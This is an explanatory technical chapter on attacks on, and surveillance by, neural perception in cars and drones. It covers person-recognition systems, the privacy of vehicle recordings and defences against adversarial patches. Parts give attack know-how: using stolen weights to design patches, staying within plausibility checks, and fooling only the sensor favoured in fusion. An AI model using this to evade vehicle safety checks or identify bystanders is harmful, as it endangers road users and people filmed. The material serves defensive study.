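An attacker with an exact copy of the weights can turn a black-box attack into a white-box one. They can calculate which changes to a sign or umbrella would mislead the network and test thousands of designs without going near the target. A substitute trained on the target's answers is less precise, but it may still be closer to the target than a public detector. In the linear example from the section on stickers and patches, if 60% of the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's, a pattern designed on the substitute shifts the target's score by 0.3. If 90% do, the shift is 1.2, close to the 1.5 that the attacker would get with the real weights. An attacker who has learned only the architecture from timing still has to train a network of that design and hope that attacks on it also work on the target.

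An attacker with a stolen network could therefore avoid one of the main obstacles in the tests on four commercial cars. The pattern would still have to work when captured by the camera, and despite any tracker, stored sign or second sensor.

A copy of the network also makes privacy attacks easier. The attacker can run membership tests on any number of pictures without the manufacturer noticing, read the exact confidence scores, and use the weights for model inversion.

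## Recognising people from cars and drones

Cars and drones record street scenes directly, so spying on people does not require rebuilding a scene from a network's updates. Anyone who holds the recording, whether a company, a police force or a thief, can run recognition software on it. The software can process everyone in view, including bystanders who never agreed to it.

### From a recording to a name

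Getting from a street recording to a name takes five steps:

1. A detector draws a box around each person and often another around the face.
2. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so a few seconds of video provide many views of one person.
3. A network converts the face, body shape or gait (way of walking) into an embedding. The software usually combines the embeddings from many frames into one.
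4. The software measures the distance between this embedding and each one in a gallery, which is a stored set of embeddings of known people.
5. If the closest entry is within a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

With the simplified embeddings from the first section, a gallery might contain Ana at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and Ben at (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). A new recording of Ana gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.2), which is 0.17 from her entry and 0.85 from Ben's. A recording of a stranger gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), which is 0.28 from Ana's entry. With a threshold of 0.3, the software identifies both recordings as Ana. A threshold of 0.2 rejects the stranger, but it would also reject a poorer view of Ana that is 0.25 from her entry.

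The software can build a history of someone's movements without identifying them, by comparing recordings with one another instead of with a gallery of known people. Each match adds a time and place. A single identification, perhaps from a clear view of the face or a number plate outside a home, then links a name to the whole history.

Researchers distinguish four tasks, which have different measures of success:

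| Task | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Do these two recordings show the same person? | Share of genuine pairs accepted, at a fixed rate of false acceptances |
| Closed-set identification | Which person in the gallery is this? | Rank-k: how often the right person is among the k closest entries |
| Open-set search | Is this person in the gallery and, if so, who is it? | Share of enrolled people missed, at a fixed rate of false alarms |
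| Re-identification | Which other recordings show this person? | Rank-1, and mean average precision, which rewards listing all the right recordings near the top |

Closed-set results look best because the person being identified is always in the gallery. Most people on a street are not on any given watch list, so open-set search is the realistic test.

Open-set search also gets harder as the gallery grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers in 0.1% of comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, a passer-by who is not in a gallery of 10 people has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1% chance of causing a false alarm. With 1,000 people in the gallery, the chance is 63%. An operator with a large gallery therefore has to set a stricter threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people in the gallery.

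### BRIAR and FarSight

In 2021, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called BRIAR to recognise people at long range and from the air. Its dataset includes recordings from up to 1,000 metres away and from altitudes of up to 400 metres, and people changed their clothes between sessions. The aircraft ranged from small quadcopters to a petrol-powered plane that can fly for eight hours, according to Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*.

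These distances require powerful lenses. Faces in the BRIAR videos have 15 to 100 pixels between the pupils, which are about 6.3 centimetres apart on a typical adult. Putting 15 pixels between the pupils at 400 metres requires a focal length of about 95,000 pixels, by the formula in the section on drones. The follow-me camera in that section's example had a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which would put both pupils in the same pixel at that distance.

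*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a complete recognition system. It finds and follows people largely with CNNs. A detector built on YOLOv5 finds bodies and faces, and YOLOv8 double-checks the bodies because the first detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people. Another CNN, ResNet-18, helps the tracker recognise someone who leaves the picture and returns. FarSight tells people apart mostly with transformers, which process the faces and supply the features for gait. A further network reduces the blur that moving air causes over long distances, but with it the share of genuine face pairs accepted rose only from 62.9% to 64.1%.

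The main test used 1,619 video tracks of 424 people, filmed from far away or from a raised viewpoint, including from drones. The software searched two galleries of about 880 people each. In each table cell, the first figure is for recordings with a visible face, and the second is for recordings where the face was hidden or too unclear to use.

| Evidence | Genuine pairs accepted (0.1% false acceptances) | Right person among the 20 closest | Enrolled people found in open-set search (1% false alarms) |
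|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% / 30.7% | 80.0% / 42.9% | 42.9% / 17.5% |
| Gait | 66.3% / 61.2% | 93.2% / 90.6% | 24.1% / 21.7% |
| Body shape | 55.4% / 47.8% | 82.9% / 79.1% | 16.9% / 13.4% |
| All three | 83.1% / 65.0% | 95.5% / 91.0% | 55.1% / 30.7% |

Gait recognition ranks the right person among the 20 closest matches from 880 candidates more than nine times out of ten, compared with about 2% for random guessing. But in open-set search, where a passer-by may not be in the gallery, it finds fewer than a quarter of the people who are. It would therefore be more useful to an investigator who already has a list of suspects than to someone scanning a crowd.

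The technology is improving quickly. When the face was visible, the FarSight version presented in 2024 accepted 18.9% of genuine pairs by gait, while the new version accepted 66.3%. In a separate 2025 test by NIST, FarSight missed 32% of enrolled people at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The gallery contained one frontal photograph of each person.

FarSight processes seven frames a second on a workstation graphics card, so a small drone would have to send its video elsewhere for analysis. The published accuracy figures combine drone footage with recordings from distant ground cameras, so they don't show how well the system works on drone footage alone.

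### Results from drones alone

*Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Myers, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reported separate results for the drone recordings in BRIAR. The study compared two transformers and two CNNs of the ResNet family, using 834 clips of 139 people and a gallery of 858. The networks received whole-body images, and the people had changed their clothes.

| Network | Right person first | Right person among the 20 closest |
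|---|---|---|
| Swin-BIDDS (transformer) | 40.5% | 80.1% |
| BIDDS (transformer) | 35.7% | 79.3% |
| LCRIM (CNN) | 18.2% | 54.1% |
| NLCRIM (CNN) | 13.7% | 54.7% |

Random guessing would put the right person first about 0.1% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of transformers, because both transformers received an extra round of training on BRIAR data and larger images. On the full set of recordings, a version of BIDDS that used the same image size as the CNNs put the right person first 30.7% of the time, compared with about 15% and 16% for the CNNs. Part of that difference may still come from the extra training.

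Re-identification is much less accurate when people change their clothes. On MARS, a ground-level dataset in which people keep the same clothes, LCRIM put the right person first 91.5% of the time. On DeepChange, where Myers and colleagues made sure that the clothes differed, it did so 13.4% of the time. The best transformer's score fell from 96.7% to 50.3%. Re-identification of this kind is therefore much better suited to following someone through an afternoon than to recognising them a month later.

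Later results from the air remain modest. *VReID-XFD* (2026) describes a challenge on very distant recordings. The winning team's first match was right 37.8% of the time when it searched ground-level recordings for a person filmed from the air, 69.7% when it searched aerial recordings for a person filmed from the ground, and 25.4% when both were aerial. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) reports another test, in which the rate fell from 36.0% to 15.9% as the drone rose from 10 to 15 metres. With the same lens, a person 15 metres away covers less than half as many pixels as one 10 metres away. But altitude alone is a poor guide to whether a drone can recognise someone, because a long lens at 400 metres can capture more detail than a wide one at 15.

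The test galleries also contain far fewer people than a city. Four benchmarks listed in *HiHR* (2026) cover between 388 and 5,000 people, and the largest is synthetic. *Seeing Across Time and Views* (2025) describes a newer dataset of 6,630 people, filmed partly by drones at 15 to 120 metres. A search among a million people would produce many more close lookalikes.

### Faces in LiDAR data

LiDAR records shape but not colour, so it seems less intrusive than a camera. In *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, Uber tells the public that the road data it collects with sensors on ordinary cars "cannot be used to identify individuals". *Face in the Beam* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could match a face in a LiDAR scan to ordinary photographs, such as those on social media.

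LiDARFace uses two CNNs to match a laser scan of a face to photographs. A U-Net fills the gaps between the laser points to make a complete depth picture of the face. A ResNet-50 then converts that picture into an embedding close to the one that a face-recognition network produces from photographs of the same person. The attacker ranks the people in a photo gallery by similarity and needs no earlier scan of the target.

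Yang and colleagues scanned 18 volunteers from only 0.6 to 1 metre away with a RoboSense M1P, a LiDAR made for cars, and marked the landmarks on each face by hand. Eight had also supplied training scans, and the system found them easily. For the other ten, the gallery combined their photographs with those of many other identities. When the researchers combined evidence from several scans and photographs, the right person was among the ten closest candidates about 23% of the time.

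Results for individual people varied widely around this average. Two of the ten people were always among the ten closest candidates, and five never were. The percentages are also only a rough guide, because the paper's figures conflict. Its results for individual people average 28% for the ten closest candidates and 39% for the 20 closest, but its text gives only 27% for the 50 closest, and a longer list can't contain the right person less often.

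The main results come from synthetic scans. The team built 3D faces from photographs and simulated the LiDAR's beams, with 3,000 points on each face. The gallery had 500 people and about 178,000 photographs. For people whose scans were not in the training data, the top match was correct about 21% of the time with a single scan. Combining several scans raised accuracy to 156 times chance, or about 31% in a gallery of 500. The abstract's figure of "up to 30.5%" for Rank-1 accuracy probably also comes from this test, not from the real scans.

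Distance is the main obstacle to using the method on the street. The researchers roughly estimate that a face about 1 metre from the sensor receives 3,000 points. The number falls with the square of the distance, so a face 10 metres away would receive about 30, and the synthetic tests went no lower than 1,000. The results are most relevant to someone passing close to a stopped car, or to future sensors with much finer resolution. They still contradict Uber's blanket statement about sensor data. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that recognised pedestrians by body shape and gait from a LiDAR in a vehicle, a method that doesn't need a detailed view of the face.

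### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watch list. The software recognises 70% of those on the list and wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of everyone else. These rates are close to FarSight's in the NIST test.

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 9,990 |
| Alarms | 7 | About 100 |

Only about one alarm in 15 is correct, even though the software wrongly flags just 1% of the people who are not on the list, because those people outnumber the people on the list by 999 to 1. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.07% while the software still caught as many people on the list. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each passed 10,000 people who are not on the list every day would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily.

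If the errors were independent, requiring two matches before raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms to about one, and the software would still find about five of the ten people. But a person who resembles someone on the list will probably do so in both recordings, so the real improvement would be smaller.

In a targeted search, each person checked is much more likely to be the suspect. If police know that a suspect is one of 100 people who were near a crime scene, the same software finds the suspect 70% of the time and produces one false alarm on average. Vehicle recordings suit this kind of search because they include the time and place.

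### What cars record and keep

A Waymo robotaxi carries up to 29 cameras. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy, updated in August, that it records video inside the car on every trip, but sound only during calls to rider support or when a rider turns on the microphones. It acknowledges that the data it processes about members of the public may include faces and number plates. The policy lets Waymo keep information for as long as it reasonably needs it for purposes such as improving its products or conducting investigations, with no fixed retention period.

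Waymo can retrieve some external recordings by place and time. It offers people in the UK about 30 seconds of blurred video if they state on a form exactly where and when a car may have filmed them. This doesn't show how long the company keeps such video or whether it can search for a particular face.

Waymo says it does not use its cameras to recognise people. An older Waymo help page, *Cameras inside the car*, says the systems that process external video are "not designed to use this data to identify individual people". The company made the same statement about its machine-learning systems and cabin video in PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis' Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads*. These assurances concern Waymo's own software and don't rule out face recognition by someone else who obtains the video.

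Uber keeps faces visible in its training recordings because eye contact and a quick turn of the head can reveal whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Uber says it doesn't identify or profile the people in them, and its contracts forbid partner companies from doing so. The recordings are still detailed enough for someone to identify or profile them anyway.

Privately owned cars record bystanders too. A parked Tesla in Sentry Mode, for example, can film people who come close and save the clips to a drive in the car. The car's owner, rather than a company policy, then determines what happens to those clips.

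In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described clips of crashes and of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that their camera recordings remained anonymous, but several of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. The employees didn't need face recognition to invade someone's privacy, because the location of a private house can be enough to identify the person who lives there.

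### Waymo and the police

On 6 July 2026, Waymo reported two of its passengers to the police in San Mateo, California. A company representative said the pair appeared on the internal camera to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window (Katsuyama, *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*, 2026). The passengers were 15 years old, and the guns were toys that fire gel balls (ABC News, *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*, 2026).

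Waymo disabled the car, and the police detained the teenagers before releasing them to their parents. The police department then wrote on Facebook, "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the department defended the stop as a response to a reported firearm. FindLaw reported that police were waiting for the cabin video before deciding on charges.

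The police said that Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour. It is unclear whether a neural network or an employee noticed it first, and Waymo did not answer Neuman's questions. The published reports don't mention face recognition. Waymo would hardly need it to find out whose trip it was, because riders book through an account. The case shows live monitoring of passengers but not identification of strangers.

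Experts disagreed about how far such monitoring should go. The security researcher Bruce Schneier compared it to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror and thought some supervision made sense. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, warned that companies could use a duty to report danger as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. A company can also keep and search its video long after a taxi driver would have forgotten a passenger.

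Waymo is more restrictive when the police approach it first. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that it will challenge, limit or reject requests that lack a valid legal process, such as a warrant or court order, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. That promise did not apply in San Mateo, where the company contacted the police itself. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose personal information to protect the safety of its customers or others. A valid legal process can also be a court order or subpoena, and some of these don't require police to show probable cause.

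Police use recordings from Waymo's external cameras. Neuman describes a 2025 hit-and-run investigation in Los Angeles in which a Waymo car had filmed the crime. Protesters in the city vandalised Waymo cars that year, apparently because they feared that police could use the video against them, but there is no evidence that police did so.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how often it hands over video, and Gizmodo reported that the company does not publish the number of requests. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* reports that police in San Francisco and Arizona had issued at least nine search warrants, but that many such requests come with gag orders and the full number is unknown. Google's transparency report lists nearly 290,000 government requests for the first half of 2025. Neuman reports that this total includes Waymo, but it covers all of Google's platforms,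 so it is of little use for counting requests about cars.

### Police drones

Police drones are spreading quickly in the United States. In "drone as first responder" programmes, a drone flies to the scene of an emergency call, often before any officer arrives. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers they need to start one, according to Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*. The aviation authority had issued more of these waivers in the previous ten months than in the seven years before that. The total includes fire and emergency services, and some agencies with waivers may not have begun flying.

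Rules have not always kept up with police use of drones. Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the city's police began using drones regularly in 2024 and expanded their use beyond what the department's written policy covered. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns for stricter limits.

London's Metropolitan Police plans to expand its use of both drones and live face recognition, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The force wants drones to cover every borough by June 2027 and credits face recognition with more than 2,000 arrests since 2024. InternetUA's June 2026 account describes the two as separate tools, with face-recognition cameras fixed to street structures and drones used to track suspects, search for missing people and support officers.

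None of these accounts shows a police drone using face recognition. FarSight's results suggest that it is technically possible with a good enough lens, at least for some of the people in view. The drone wouldn't need the software, because the police could save the video and run it through a separate face-recognition system later. A description of the drone's equipment is therefore not enough to tell whether the people it films will be identified.

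## Defending perception against attack

The defences below aim to keep a car or drone safe when someone manipulates what its sensors receive. They do not protect the privacy of the people it records, because recognising people with a network does not require deceiving it. They also assume that the network itself is intact (the section on tampering covers remedies for backdoors and flipped bits).

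### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. The aim is to find the weights θ that give

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The change δ can be anything in S, the set of changes that the developer expects an attacker to make. The inner "max" is the attack, usually a few steps of the iterated gradient sign method. The outer "min" is ordinary gradient descent on the altered images.

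Madry and colleagues tested this method in 2017 on CIFAR-10's small photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Under a white-box attack, a CNN trained this way was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary CNN. On unaltered photographs, it was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary CNN. Later networks, trained with much more data and computing power, have exceeded 70% under attack on the same benchmark. Training with seven attack steps per image takes roughly eight times as much computation, but the finished network runs at its normal speed, which suits a car or drone. The method can also make it easier to identify which images were used in training, a privacy risk that the next section covers.

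The protection may not extend to changes outside S. For example, suppose the sizes of the 150,528 weights in the earlier linear score add up to 150. Network A spreads this total evenly over the image, while network B puts half of it in one square that covers 1% of the image. Changing every input by 0.01 can shift either score by 1.5, so training against small changes everywhere does not favor A over B. But a patch that covers the square and changes each input there by 0.5 can shift A's score by 0.75 and B's by 37.5. A carmaker that trains only against faint changes could end up with a network that a single sticker can fool.

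### Erasing a patch before detection

Software can also look for a patch and erase it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences of this general kind on 11 detectors. The attackers knew each detector's weights, but in the main test they did not know the defence. The table shows six of the nine defences. Its third column gives the average precision, out of 100, for detecting people under hiding attacks.

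| Defence | Method | Average precision | Time per image | If the attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | | |
| NutNet | Compares the image with what a generative model expects | 76.5 | 71 ms | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Separates the patch by its meaning in the scene | 76.1 | About 30 s | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches as if they were objects | 75.9 | 459 ms | Weakened |
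| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt changes in brightness | 71.6 | 832 ms | Smoother patches get past it |
| SAC | Marks the pixels that belong to a patch | 60.9 | 44 ms | Easily bypassed |
| DIFFender | Uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator | 56.2 | 12.2 s | Less affected than NutNet |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1 metre in the 71 milliseconds NutNet takes and more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds PAD takes. PAD also did worse than many of the other defences on 540 photographs taken with printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches. Erasing a person from the image by mistake could hide a pedestrian from the car, just as a successful attack would.

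Patches that resemble ordinary pictures are harder to remove. The best defence raised average precision by 10 and 13 points against two such kinds, and by 36 to 43 points against three more conspicuous kinds. However, the natural-looking patches also left less room for improvement, because average precision stayed above 70 even without a defence.

Retraining the defences on a wider variety of patches helped some more than others. SAC's average precision against a kind of patch absent from the new training data rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4.

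Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large, complex model and DIFFender's to the randomness of its image generator. Both features make it hard to calculate gradients through the defence. This is weak assurance because an attacker can often approximate the gradients or search without them, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed for other defences in 2018. Zmask and Jedi scored lower but have a sounder basis. They detect properties that make a patch effective, such as unusually strong responses inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties to avoid detection also weakens the patch.

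A newer proposal, *DisPatch* (2025), uses a diffusion model to replace patches with harmless content. Switching from a CNN to a transformer is not a dependable defence. In the *DisPatch* tests without a defence, the transformer-based detector DETR resisted hiding attacks better than the CNNs YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. But of the 11 detectors Zheng and colleagues tested, the related DDETR was the most vulnerable, with an average precision of 4.6.

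### Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does this for classifiers:

1. Choose a set of masks such that any patch of the given size, wherever it is, fits completely under at least one of them.
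2. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
4. If no answer passes that test, return the majority answer from step 2.

Suppose a clean picture of a stop sign is classified as "stop" under every pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch, and mask M covers it. The attacked and clean pictures are identical once M is applied to both, so the attacked picture is also classified as "stop" whatever second mask the software adds.

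In step 2, the answers can therefore agree only on "stop". In step 3, any mask that gives a wrong answer fails the test, because adding M changes the answer back to "stop". If "stop" is in the minority, M passes the test and the defense returns "stop", and if "stop" is in the majority, step 4 returns it.

The proof requires the network to recognise the picture under every pair of masks, but a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed-limit sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) addresses this by training classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks. On German signs, certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a proof) rose from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%. Accuracy against actual adversarial patches rose from about 74% to 80.9–85.7%.

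Running time is another obstacle. With 36 masks, checking the proof for one image takes 666 classifications, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair. At 5 milliseconds each, they take 3.3 seconds. A clean image usually needs only the 36 classifications of step 2, which take 0.18 seconds.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks that covers every possible patch position k times. It reports a certified accuracy of 69.8% for a ResNet CNN on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 53.0% for PatchCleanser. The two methods had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

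However, the voting rule appears to have a flaw. When the answers disagree, the software returns an answer that occurs exactly k times. Suppose k is 6 and the patch is visible in 34 of 40 masked images. If an attacker changed the answers for exactly six of those 34 images from "stop" to "speed limit", the software would return "speed limit", even though "stop" would still occur 34 times. The higher figures therefore need confirmation.

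Most certificates also start from a clean image, but the image a car receives on the road may already contain a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a method that can certify the answer for such an image by comparing results under up to four masks. They tested it on ImageNet pictures with a patch that covered 0.5% of the picture and fooled the undefended classifier. The method returned the right answer with a certificate for 35.1% of these pictures, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none.

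A car could slow down when a certificate is missing, but it would then often slow down when there is no attack. At the same patch size, 57.8% of clean ImageNet pictures received a correct answer with a certificate. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. A car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres in that time.

### Certificates for detectors

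Detectors are harder to certify because they have to find an unknown number of objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, hiding one side of the image and then the other, which makes 120 runs. A patch beside a pedestrian will usually be hidden in at least one run that leaves most of the pedestrian visible, and the attacker cannot influence that run.

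The software then removes duplicate boxes, and the proof has to show that an attacker can't exploit this step. The software drops a box from a half-hidden image only if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of that box. Suppose a pedestrian occupies 5,000 pixels, and a half-hidden image gives a box of 3,000 pixels, 300 of which lie outside the pedestrian. A full-image box can replace it only if the two share more than 1,800 pixels, and at least 1,500 of those lie on the pedestrian. In this example, the final output therefore always includes a box covering at least 30% of the pedestrian.

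The table gives certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which such a proof exists, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are standard photograph collections. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, and the other detector uses a transformer called Swin as its backbone.

| Position of the patch | YOLOR, VOC | YOLOR, COCO | Swin, VOC | Swin, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% | 68.0% | 34.9% |
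| Close to it | 46.7% | 28.8% | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 11.7% |

Without an attack, the detectors were set to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO. With a patch on the object, YOLOR's guarantee therefore covers about a quarter as many COCO objects as the detector normally finds. In these results, an object counts as detected if the final box covers any part of it, however small. Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point.

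These 2022 figures still seem to be the best available for detectors. Zheng and colleagues included ObjectSeeker and its predecessor, DetectorGuard, as the certified defences in their 2025 comparison. Against one common attack on Faster R-CNN, average precision was 43.7 without a defence, 71.5 with ObjectSeeker and 86.1 with NutNet, which offers no guarantee against other attacks.

With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per VOC image. That delay might be just tolerable in a car, but few vehicles could devote that much hardware to the task, and a small drone couldn't carry it.

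Whether a 1% limit is useful depends on the camera and the patch. In an image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, it allows a square patch 144 pixels on each side. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square sticker half a metre wide stays within the limit until the car is 3.5 metres away, but a square poster 4 metres wide exceeds it once the car is within 28 metres. The guarantee also covers only hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker keeps boxes that appear in any of its runs, so it may give an appearing attack more chances to succeed.

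### Checks across time and between sensors

Software can also check whether detections are physically plausible. At 50 km/h and 18 updates a second, a stationary pedestrian ahead should come 0.77 metres closer with each update. If the distance shrinks by 1.5 metres instead, the pedestrian would have to be running towards the car at 47 km/h, so something is wrong with the measurement.

An attacker who knows about this check can stay within its limits. Adding a false 0.2 metres to a person's position at each update makes them appear to run at a plausible 3.6 metres per second, and the error reaches 7.2 metres after two seconds. Xie and colleagues similarly designed some of FlyTrap's umbrella patterns to pass consistency checks, so PercepGuard rarely raised an alarm. The spatial memory in some commercial cars happens to protect against hiding attacks, but it also preserves false signs.

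LiDAR data allow another check, because a solid object blocks the laser. If the sensor reports a pedestrian 10 metres away but also receives echoes from a wall directly behind it, the pedestrian's points are probably false. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes defences that use such patterns and filters that clean up detections before they reach the planner. These methods do not detect a misleading 3D-printed object, because it also blocks the laser.

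Khan and colleagues found a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors. They also warn that attackers can target the rules for resolving conflicts between sensors. If a car uses the LiDAR reading whenever it conflicts with the camera's, an attacker needs to fool only the LiDAR.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against the repeating patterns that confuse stereo cameras. A check on a single pair of images can't easily identify the right depth, because several depths fit the images equally well. The geometry suggests that adding a third camera at a different spacing could help. In the earlier example, stripes that repeat every three pixels gave possible depths of 21, 12 and 8.4 metres for lenses 0.12 metres apart. For lenses 0.2 metres apart, the possible depths around 12 metres are 16.2, 12 and 9.5 metres. Of these depths, only 12 metres fits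 both pairs, and the next depth that does is 5.25 metres.

A third camera would leave the attacker fewer false depths to choose from, but it would not rule them all out, and noise in real images would make them harder to tell from true ones. The camera would also add hardware, as would the separate distance measurement that could counter FlyTrap, and extra hardware is hardest to fit on small drones.

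### Detecting attacks on end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving system may not output the bounding boxes that the usual plausibility checks examine. *AD²* describes an attack detector that works directly on the camera images. A small CNN summarises the images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. One transformer then compares the images across cameras, a second compares them across the two moments, and a final layer labels the newest images as normal or as one of three attacks.

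The three attacks are blur caused by sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that create ghost objects. The paper first measured their effect on two driving systems in the CARLA simulator, using a score out of 100 that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and ignored signals. Continuous blur reduced the score of one system, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.1. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still reduced it to 36.

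The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, which is negligible compared with the driving network's running time. An older detector, CyberDet, took 0.26 milliseconds and misclassified 2.5% of normal samples as attacks.

The perfect score came from a test that used the same three attacks as the training, simulated on a different route, with attackers who didn't know about the detector. Two methods that learned only what normal images look like recognised the blur but could not separate the other attacks from normal driving, so there is little reason to expect *AD²* to recognise an unfamiliar attack. According to the paper, attackers would need very precise sound or radio signals to adapt to the detector. This requirement is less of an obstacle for the pixel changes, which an attacker calculates on a computer.

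### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers add a runtime monitor on the assumption that the main system will sometimes be wrong. The monitor compares the vehicle's state with a safety limit and hands control to a simpler controller before the vehicle crosses that limit. Engineers can verify the simpler controller mathematically because it does very little, such as braking in a straight line.

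For a car, the limit can be the stopping distance,

v · t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 4.2 + 16.1 ≈ 20.2 metres. It covers another 0.8 metres between updates, so the monitor has to take over when the clear distance ahead falls to about 21 metres.

Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera network, but radar detects an obstacle 25 metres away. The main system keeps driving, the monitor takes over at 21 metres and the car stops in time. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 36 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian, unless the monitor had adjusted its limit. The proof holds only if its assumptions about the brakes, the road and the measured distance are correct.

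An attack on the sensor that supplies that distance also defeats the monitor, so the monitor should rely on a sensor other than the one most exposed to attack, if the vehicle has another. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers* examines whether safety controllers can keep a car safe when false LiDAR data get past the earlier defences.

A drone can't simply stop when its camera-based position becomes unreliable. Suppose the monitor detects this while the drone is hovering at 30 metres. A simple controller can keep the drone level with its motion sensors and descend at 2 metres per second, using air pressure to estimate height. The descent takes 15 seconds, so if the wind pushes the drone sideways at 1 metre per second, it will land up to 15 metres away, and at 3 metres per second up to 45 metres away.

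The monitor therefore has to act while the ground within that radius is still free of people and the battery can still power the descent. A busy street may never be clear of people. Satellite positioning would reduce the drift, unless the attacker is falsifying that too. The drone also has to land without the cameras that normally help it avoid walls and wires.

Caution can make a car drive worse even when nobody attacks it. Interfuser, the second driving system in the *AD²* tests, has a safety controller that limits its actions. With blur on every eleventh frame, it scored 70, compared with Transfuser's 36. But without an attack it completed only 74% of the route, because it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. In some runs it scored higher under attack than without one, so results from this single route are only a rough guide.

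### False alarms as a danger and a target

A low false-alarm rate per image can still be far too high for driving. DetectorGuard, which raises an alert instead of correcting the detection, needs only about twice the computing time of an undefended detector. When paired with YOLOR, it gave false alerts on 5.2% of clean VOC images. At 18 updates a second, that rate would average almost one false alert per second.

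*AD²* gave no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.2%. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that could mean one false alarm every 24 seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would filter out isolated errors, but a patch of glare may cause the same error in many successive frames.

If each alarm triggered emergency braking, the main danger would be a rear-end collision. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver 10 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 32 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the cars do not collide.

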